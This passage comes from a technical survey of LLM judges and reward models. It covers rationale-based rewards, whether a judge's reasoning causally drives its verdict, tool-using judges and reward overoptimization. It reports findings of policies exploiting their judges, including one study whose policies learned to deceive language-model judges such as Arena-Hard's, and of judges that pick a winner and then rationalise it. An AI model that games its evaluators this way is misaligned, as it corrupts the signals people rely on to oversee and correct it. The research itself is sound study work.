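| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

On the familiar material, the combined reward raised consistency by 0.121. In creative writing, the gain was only 0.014, equivalent to fully matching the human reasons on three more pairs, which could easily be chance. The combined reward more clearly avoided the loss that outcome-only training caused there.

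Outcome-only training also raised the share of one-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, from 17.8% to 62.0% of all reasons. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the outcome-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the human lists contain mainly faults. The instructions for splitting the explanations told GPT-5 to keep only problems, so a judge that switches from criticism to praise can lose credit without overlooking anything. In one published example, the outcome-only judge compared two descriptions of a video-game character's moves. It noted that the better one had all the required sections, but got no credit for matching the human reason, which was that the worse one lacked a section. It also noticed a misspelled name that was not on the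 human list. Its consistency for the pair was zero.

Other failures are real. For example, on a question about a Python conversion tool, the outcome-only judge praised a command option that the annotators had identified as wrong. The untrained judge made the same mistake, so outcome-only training failed to correct it but did not cause it.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence that the combined reward helps:

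| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome-only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B, combined | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B, outcome-only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30B, combined | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, the two rewards produced almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 verdicts, but the judges differed on outside benchmarks, as they would if the outcome-only judge had learned cues specific to its training data. The 30B judge's gain on JudgeBench is 22 of 350 pairs, mostly in general knowledge and coding. Its RM-Bench gain comes entirely from chat and code, which HelpSteer3 also covers, so the results show better transfer to new sources rather than to new subjects. Wang and colleagues don't compare these judges with their untrained versions on the two benchmarks, so it is unclear whether outcome-only training helped or hurt.

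The gain may not come only from better reasons, because the combined reward, like Think-J's graded reward, also lets the judge learn from groups in which every verdict is correct. For example, if four of the eight outputs in such a group have a rationale score of 0.75 and the other four have 0.25, their advantages are +1 and −1. A control could replace the human reasons with reasons from unrelated pairs, so that the scores still vary but no longer measure the quality of the judge's reasons.

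A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Wang and colleagues also used each 30B judge to train a policy, and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts. On the creative writing prompts, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the combined judge. On the remaining prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap.

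The method's main drawback is that it needs human explanations, which most preference datasets lack. Language models can't yet supply them, since even the best recover only about 40% of the reasons people give. If a model wrote the reference reasons, the judge would earn reward for repeating that model's oversights.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A judge could choose a response because it is longer, then list the faults that people would find in the shorter one. Its consistency would be high, even though its reasons played no part in the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the scores for the verdict and the reasons encourages the judge to get both right, but doesn't test whether the verdict depends on the reasons.

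Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this dependence in models that solve problems. They cut a model's reasoning short after each token and measured how probable its final answer already was. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T, the causal importance of the reasoning is

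$$CIR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are. Suppose that a judge would choose the superposition answer about Schrödinger's cat with probability 0.95 before writing anything and 0.97 at the end. The divergence at the start is about 0.001 (using natural logarithms), so the reasoning hardly matters. If the judge starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.97, the divergence at the start is about 0.16.

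Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward based on the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers agreed. Sufficiency fell on 17 kinds of puzzle.

They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the other puzzles, the model trained with reasoning was 18 percentage points more accurate. The judge studies described earlier did not include a comparison with reinforcement learning without reasoning.

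The result may not carry over directly to judges, because Yu and colleagues preferred puzzles with many possible answers. A choice between two responses is easier to make without reasoning, so the problem could be worse for judges. Researchers could test this by stopping Wang and colleagues' two judges partway through their reasons and asking for a verdict. If the combined reward makes reasons matter more, the judge trained with it should change its verdict more often than the other judge.

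Two remedies worked for the puzzles. The first was to fine-tune the model on reasoning from o3-mini before reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues tried on eight puzzles with low scores. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without any examples. Such distillation might therefore make a judge's verdict depend more on its reasoning, even where it adds little accuracy. The second remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. This doesn't require human explanations, but it would also reward a judge whose verdict depends on counting emoji, so human reasons are still needed to tell whether the reasoning is good.

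### Rewards from the judge's own agreement

Other groups use the judge's own outputs instead of human explanations. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also does without preference labels. Its judge assesses each pair eight times, and a program averages the verdicts, counting −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The program then adds the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If five verdicts favour the first response and three the second, the current average is −0.25. With a past average of +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the second response is labelled better despite losing the current vote.

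An output that agrees with this label earns 1, plus 0.1 if its written critique is among those most similar to the others in the group. The results below compare the method with GRPO on human labels, with averages taken over five benchmarks.

| | 4B, average | 4B, JudgeBench | 8B, average | 8B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.6% | 50.0% | 70.9% | 54.3% |
| GRPO with human labels | 69.8% | 51.1% | 72.5% | 55.4% |
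| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 56.1% | 73.5% | 56.9% |

ConsistRM scores about a point higher on average than training with human labels. Its lead on JudgeBench is five points with the 4B model but only 1.5 points, or about five pairs, with the 8B model, so the five-point lead may be partly luck.

Agreement is a weak safeguard against shortcuts, because a judge that always follows the same cue will always give the same verdict. The bonus for similar critiques can also have a larger effect than its size suggests. If all eight verdicts match the label and half of the outputs get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. On easy pairs, the judge therefore learns only to write critiques that resemble one another, and generic praise could earn the bonus as easily as a careful check.

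Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) supervise the analysis more directly in *ReflectRM*. They train one judge to choose between two responses and also between two analyses, in the same format. For the cat pair, the second task might compare an analysis that identifies the physics error with one that praises the writing. The second task gives the judge a training signal for good analysis that a verdict alone can't provide, as long as the analysis labels don't reward a confident style.

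### Checking with code and search

Shortcuts can win out over checking when checking is unreliable, and giving the judge tools makes it more reliable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained TIR-Judge to write and run Python code before its verdict. In one example, a user asks for a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter "o". An untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 in the first response and 20 in the second, then chose the second for supposedly having more. TIR-Judge ran a short program, found that the counts were 58 and 60 and that the second response included lower-case letters, and correctly chose the first.

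TIR-Judge receives the full reward of 1 for a correct verdict only if its code runs without errors, it makes at most three calls, and its output follows the required format. Otherwise, it receives 0.1 for a correct verdict. On safety and general chat, the judge must also avoid using code to receive the full reward, which discourages pointless calls.

The gains depend strongly on the subject. These are results on the five parts of PPE Correctness for the 8B judge trained without distillation:

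| Test | Untrained Qwen3-8B | TIR-Judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 58.4% | 80.8% | 22.4 points |
| Mathematics | 80.2% | 94.0% | 13.8 points |
| Programming | 57.8% | 68.8% | 11.0 points |
| Broad knowledge | 73.8% | 76.6% | 2.8 points |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 58.5% | 1.2 points |

The judge improved most on tasks where a program can check the response. These tasks are also the most similar to its training data, which included prompts from the same mathematics collection and many instructions that a program can verify. The judge's improvement on IFBench, from 61.3% to 68.9%, is better evidence of transfer because many of the instructions there can't be checked by a program.

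Giving the untrained model a code interpreter raised its average on PPE Correctness by only 0.2 points, so the judge had to learn how to use it. Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code. It did worse than the judge with code on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety. Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own successful outputs, without reinforcement learning, brought only modest gains, much like the STaR result described earlier.

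Code can't establish whether a medical claim is true, so Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025, *OPENREWARD*) trained a judge that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge learned to skip searching and answer directly, and its performance dropped. When they rewarded correct tool choices regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much. Their final reward avoided both problems by giving credit for tool use only when the verdict was correct.

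The resulting 7B judge, OpenReward, averaged 91.3% on test pairs built the same way as its training pairs, compared with 54.3% for RRM-7B. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5% and RRM-7B 78.1%, which reduced the lead from 37 points to 0.4.

The way Hu and colleagues built their pairs may explain some of this. A language model answered each question twice, once with a reference document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as better. A judge can partly learn to recognise such answers by their style. When the researchers trained RM-R1 on the same pairs without search, its accuracy still rose from 54.2% to 68.0%.

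The comparison with RM-R1 on outside material is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues measured 68.3% for the 7B RM-R1 on RewardBench, well below OpenReward's 77.7%, but Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for the same model. If the higher figure is right, RM-R1 beats OpenReward on that benchmark without searching for anything.

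## Whether a better judge trains a better model

Developers build judges mainly to train policies. During training, a policy drifts towards responses that its judge overrates, so a judging error that is rare on a benchmark can become common.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose that a judge adds a bonus b to the score of any answer that ends with a certain phrase, and that the policy uses the phrase in 1% of its answers before training. Under an objective that subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

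$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the answer, training multiplies its odds by e^{b/β}. With b = 1 and β = 0.2, that factor is about 148, and the share of answers containing the phrase rises from 1% to 60%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. On a benchmark where 1% of answers contain the phrase, the error could change at most 2% of verdicts, because it matters only when exactly one response in a pair has the phrase.

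Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with scalar reward models. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and its labels trained smaller "proxy" models, which supplied the rewards. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell, even though its proxy score was still improving. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

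$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where α and γ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^{α/γ − 1}. It returns to zero, the policy's score before training, at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Larger policies scored higher overall, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising its gold score, so it worked no better than stopping training at the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out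 that the position of the peak must also depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on.

### Higher accuracy, lower-rated policies

Raychev and colleagues used a similar design to study judges in creative writing. Their reference evaluator was a Qwen3-32B model trained with SFT on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that had more votes labelled as better. It gave verdicts without reasoning, and these matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs, on which they trained their smaller judges.

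On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges trained with GRPO agreed with these labels more often than the answer-only judges trained with SFT. The 4B reasoning judge reached 83.2% agreement.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies through online DPO, on pairs of new stories from the current policy. The reference evaluator compared stories from successive versions of the policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A version rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons between them.

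The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy was ahead when both policies were at their best. A negative number means the reasoning judge's policy was better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
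| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals lie above zero, but all the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sampled comparisons. Each setting has one training run per judge, so the intervals don't show how much a repeat run might differ.

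Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In a separate set of ratings for 4B policies and judges, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. By the reference evaluator's ratings, the earlier policy would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one, so the policy was overoptimising against its judge.

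Another experiment avoided the difference in format by comparing two reasoning judges. The 4B judge saved after 250 steps of GRPO was less accurate than the one saved after 300 steps (79.2% against 82.3%), but it trained a better policy. The difference in accuracy is small and the finding may not repeat, but this result is a reason not to assume that the latest checkpoint is best.

The DPO loss helps to explain how this can happen. For a pair of stories, let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the better story minus that for the worse one, with both measured relative to the reference model in the DPO loss. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by

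$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{correct}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

Two judges with the same accuracy can train very different policies, because the effect of an error depends on which pair the judge gets wrong. If a judge's errors all favour longer stories, they push the policy towards longer stories, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

### How much depends on the reference evaluator

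The comparison between reasoning and answer-only judges changes the training method along with the format. It also relies on a reference evaluator that resembles the answer-only judges. Like them, the evaluator comes from the Qwen3 family, was trained with SFT and answers without reasoning. On unfamiliar stories, the evaluator and the answer-only judges may all fall back on the same preferences from their original Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested it.

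In a small check, another judge, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the best versions of the 4B policies. It preferred the stories from the answer-only judges' policies in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes 50%.

However, 42 wins is also well below the roughly 60 in 80 that the main ratings predict. The policies in the check had leads of 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%. At least part of the lead therefore seems to depend on the judge, although Qwen3-235B was also given more detailed criteria. High ratings didn't guarantee varied writing either. With a 4B policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

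*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its reference evaluator, which also labelled the judges' training data, was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges easily learned to exploit them, while policies trained with reasoning judges received high ratings from gpt-oss-120b. In both studies, the judges that shared the reference evaluator's format trained the higher-rated policies. Two studies can't establish that the shared format is the cause, but the pattern is a reason to use more than one kind of reference evaluator.

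The highly rated policies in the second study had also learned to deceive language-model judges, including those used in Arena-Hard. Agreement between two automated judges is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer a policy's responses.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a number for every response, whereas online DPO needs only a winner for each pair. A common solution is to reward each response with the judge's probability of preferring it to another response from the same policy. This works better with a judge that answers immediately than with one that reasons first, because once a judge has written that response A is better, it gives the letter "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly or much better.

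Suppose six of eight responses beat the comparison response. Their rewards are close to 1, so they get nearly the same advantage, and the policy learns little about which of the six is best. If all eight beat it, four with a win probability of 0.999 and four with 0.998, GRPO turns this meaningless difference into advantages close to +1 and −1.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge only to rank responses. In its first method, the judge compares the policy's responses with one another, and each response's reward is its number of wins. With eight responses and consistent verdicts, the rewards run from 7 to 0, giving advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. If the verdicts form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a program looks for the ranking that conflicts least with the judge's votes.

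In the second method, the judge compares each response with a set of "anchor" responses from a fixed model, and the response's reward is the number of anchors it beats. With eight responses and eight anchors, this takes 64 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of responses takes 28. The method therefore saves computation only with larger groups or fewer anchors.

A strict ranking can't capture how much better one response is than another, although the researchers say that counting wins does. Eight responses receive the rewards 0 to 7 whether they are nearly identical or very different. Fixed anchors provide a more stable standard, since several similar responses can beat the same number of them. But as the policy improves, more of its responses may eventually beat every anchor and receive the same reward.

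To test the methods, the researchers used SFT to train a judge and a scalar model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same preference labels. The judge also learned from people's written explanations. They used each reward model to train a Llama 8B policy with GRPO. The table gives percentage scores for policies that reason before answering. Language models grade the responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard v2, while MATH-500 has known answers.

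| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Judge's probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins over other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

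When its probabilities were used as rewards, the reasoning judge had only a small lead over the scalar model, and none on MATH-500. Rewarding wins over anchors instead raised all three scores. On MATH-500, the policy answered 33 more of the 500 problems correctly, which is useful evidence because a policy can't raise that score just by writing answers the judge favours. How developers convert verdicts into rewards can therefore matter as much as whether they use a judge or a scalar model.

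### One set of criteria for every response

A judge that scores each response separately gives GRPO a number directly, but it may apply different standards to different responses, such as marking one explanation of Schrödinger's cat on accuracy and another on clarity. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B judge to write its criteria after reading only the question, then score every response against them from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

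The researchers first tried shared criteria with Qwen3-Max, without training it. Compared with scoring each response directly, this raised accuracy by 0.6 points on RewardBench, 3.1 on RewardBench 2 and 3.2 on RM-Bench. In their setup, these benchmarks have two, four and six responses per question, respectively. The gain was smallest on the benchmark with the fewest responses to compare, although the benchmarks differ in other ways.

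The training data consisted of about 5,700 preference pairs. The judge first learned the format from about 2,200 examples by Qwen3-Max. For each question, it wrote four sets of criteria and used each set to score both responses twice. Suppose that, using one set, it scores the better response 8 and 6 and the worse one 7 and 5. The better response wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria receive a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 beats both of the worse response's scores, while the one that gave 6 gets 0.5 because 6 beats only one. GRPO can therefore reward good criteria and good scoring separately, using only the original preference labels.

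The resulting judge, CE-RM-4B, averaged 77.4% over five benchmarks. CompassJudger1-32B, an older and much larger judge that also scores one response at a time, averaged 56.5%. The researchers used each of them to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on groups of eight responses, and repeated this with a version of their own judge that lacked shared criteria. These are the Arena-Hard scores:

| Judge used in training | Original prompts | Newer hard prompts | Creative writing |
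|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Here the judge with the higher benchmark scores also trained the better policy, by a wide margin on creative writing. CE-RM-4B and CompassJudger differ in almost every respect, but another test kept the judge the same. With groups of four responses, averaging four of CE-RM-4B's scores for each response raised its benchmark average from 77.4% to 80.2%. The policy's score on creative writing rose from 42.9 to 48.0, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Its gains on the other two sets were smaller. Averaging reduces both random errors and ties, so the improvement could come from either.

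### Less accurate ratings, fewer ties

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy from the number of ties. Each of its medical and scientific questions has a list of weighted criteria. The judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted result. In one version the judge answers true or false, and in the other it gives a rating from 0 to 10.

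The researchers trained two small policies using two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, and tested them on four benchmarks. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the policies' answers. Ratings produced the higher average score in ten of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Yet ratings had made gpt-oss-20b's judgements less accurate in all four settings where the researchers compared them with the majority vote of three stronger models.

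The number of ties may explain this. If six of eight responses receive a reward of 0.8, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and GRPO gives those six responses the same advantage. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, but the benefit was modest. With gpt-oss-20b, the changes ranged from −0.002 to +0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the smaller judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

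Accuracy and usefulness were more closely linked when the researchers varied other parts of the procedure. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria at once lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after the verdict. Giving the verdict first produced the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the 3B judge. It also gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Neither judge had been trained specifically to judge, so these results don't show that a judge trained with GRPO would do better without reasoning first.

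### A probe that trains a better policy than a larger judge

A reward model can also use a language model's internal state without generating any text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal state after the model has processed a question, a response and a criterion. It outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. The researchers trained the probe on labels from GPT-4o and left the language model unchanged.

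They compared probes on Qwen3 models of four sizes with an 8B Qwen3 judge that writes its verdicts. Each provided rewards for training the same 4B policy on science questions with GRPO. The middle column shows each one's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses, measured by macro-F1 from 0 to 1. The last column shows GPT-4o's average score for the trained policy.

| Reward model | Agreement on fixed responses | Policy score |
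|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best policy and took 2.3 hours to judge responses, compared with 25.0 hours for the 8B judge. Total training time fell by only about 20%, because the policy still had to generate its responses.

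The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained the worst of the five policies, while the 8B judge agreed least and trained the second-best. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes scored more of the policy's responses near the limit of the scale, which left GRPO less variation in reward to learn from. The agreement figures may not apply exactly to the probes used as rewards, because the researchers fitted the 1.7B reward probe separately on 500 responses.

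GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and graded the policies, so the grading may favour the probes over the judge. Members of the research team preferred the 1.7B probe's policy to the untrained policy in 72 of 100 blind comparisons, but they did not compare it with the judge's policy. The 8B judge also had no training for this task. The experiment shows that a low-compute supervised reward model can work well, but it did not test one against a judge trained by reinforcement learning.

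### Which errors pass to the policy

A judge's accuracy measures how often it is right, but not whether its errors have anything in common. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors affect a policy's behaviour on new questions. In 814 training runs, they used GRPO to teach 7B and 8B models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

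Errors about individual answers were mostly limited to the training questions. On those questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was three points.

A judge's errors spread much further when they concern a whole kind of question. The 750 training questions for one set of runs included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of those answers. Llama then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about capitals of former states that it had answered correctly before training, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals. Training hadn't erased the answers, since Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions when the researchers blocked the words "I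 don't know".

The judge also rated the correct answer highly, giving "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, it accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which required a probability above 0.98. Slight uncertainty about former states was then enough for the judge to reject an answer such as "Rome", and the policy learned a general rule from a few such rejections.

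To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of known former capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges, at the strict setting, didn't solve the problem, because most of the judges shared the doubt. The policy's accuracy and its overall refusal rate didn't reveal the loss.

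Training with the answer key or a much stronger judge helped less than expected, correcting only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. These results come from short factual answers with a strong KL penalty, and may not apply to essays or stories. For short factual questions, a developer could check in advance which kinds of correct answer a judge tends to reject.

### When better judges did train better policies

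Accuracy still matters despite these reversals. The judge trained on human reasons, described in the previous section, beat its outcome-only counterpart on outside benchmarks and trained a better policy for creative writing.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training the 4B judges raised the peak ratings of their policies from 476 to 961 for answer-only judges and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges. Larger judges usually helped too. With a 4B policy and answer-only judges, the average rating of the five best versions was 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. With reasoning judges, however, the average was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1,488) than with the 14B judge (1,437).

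Most of these gains came from large improvements in the judge. GRPO added 23 points to the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy, and CE-RM-4B scored 21 points higher than CompassJudger. The reversals between reward models of the same kind involved much smaller differences, such as three points between two checkpoints or 0.03 in macro-F1 between the 1.7B and 8B probes. Ties, saturated scores and shared errors can easily matter more than such small differences in accuracy. Between different kinds of reward model, such as the 8B probe and the 8B judge, even a large lead on fixed responses may not carry over to training.

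A more direct test would have people label responses from the policy at several points during training, then measure the judge's accuracy against those labels. Raychev and colleagues could not reconstruct even their judges' agreement with the reference evaluator on such responses, because their saved records don't identify the individual prompts and responses. Their Elo ratings show that the policies got worse, but they don't show when the judges began to make more mistakes or on which stories.
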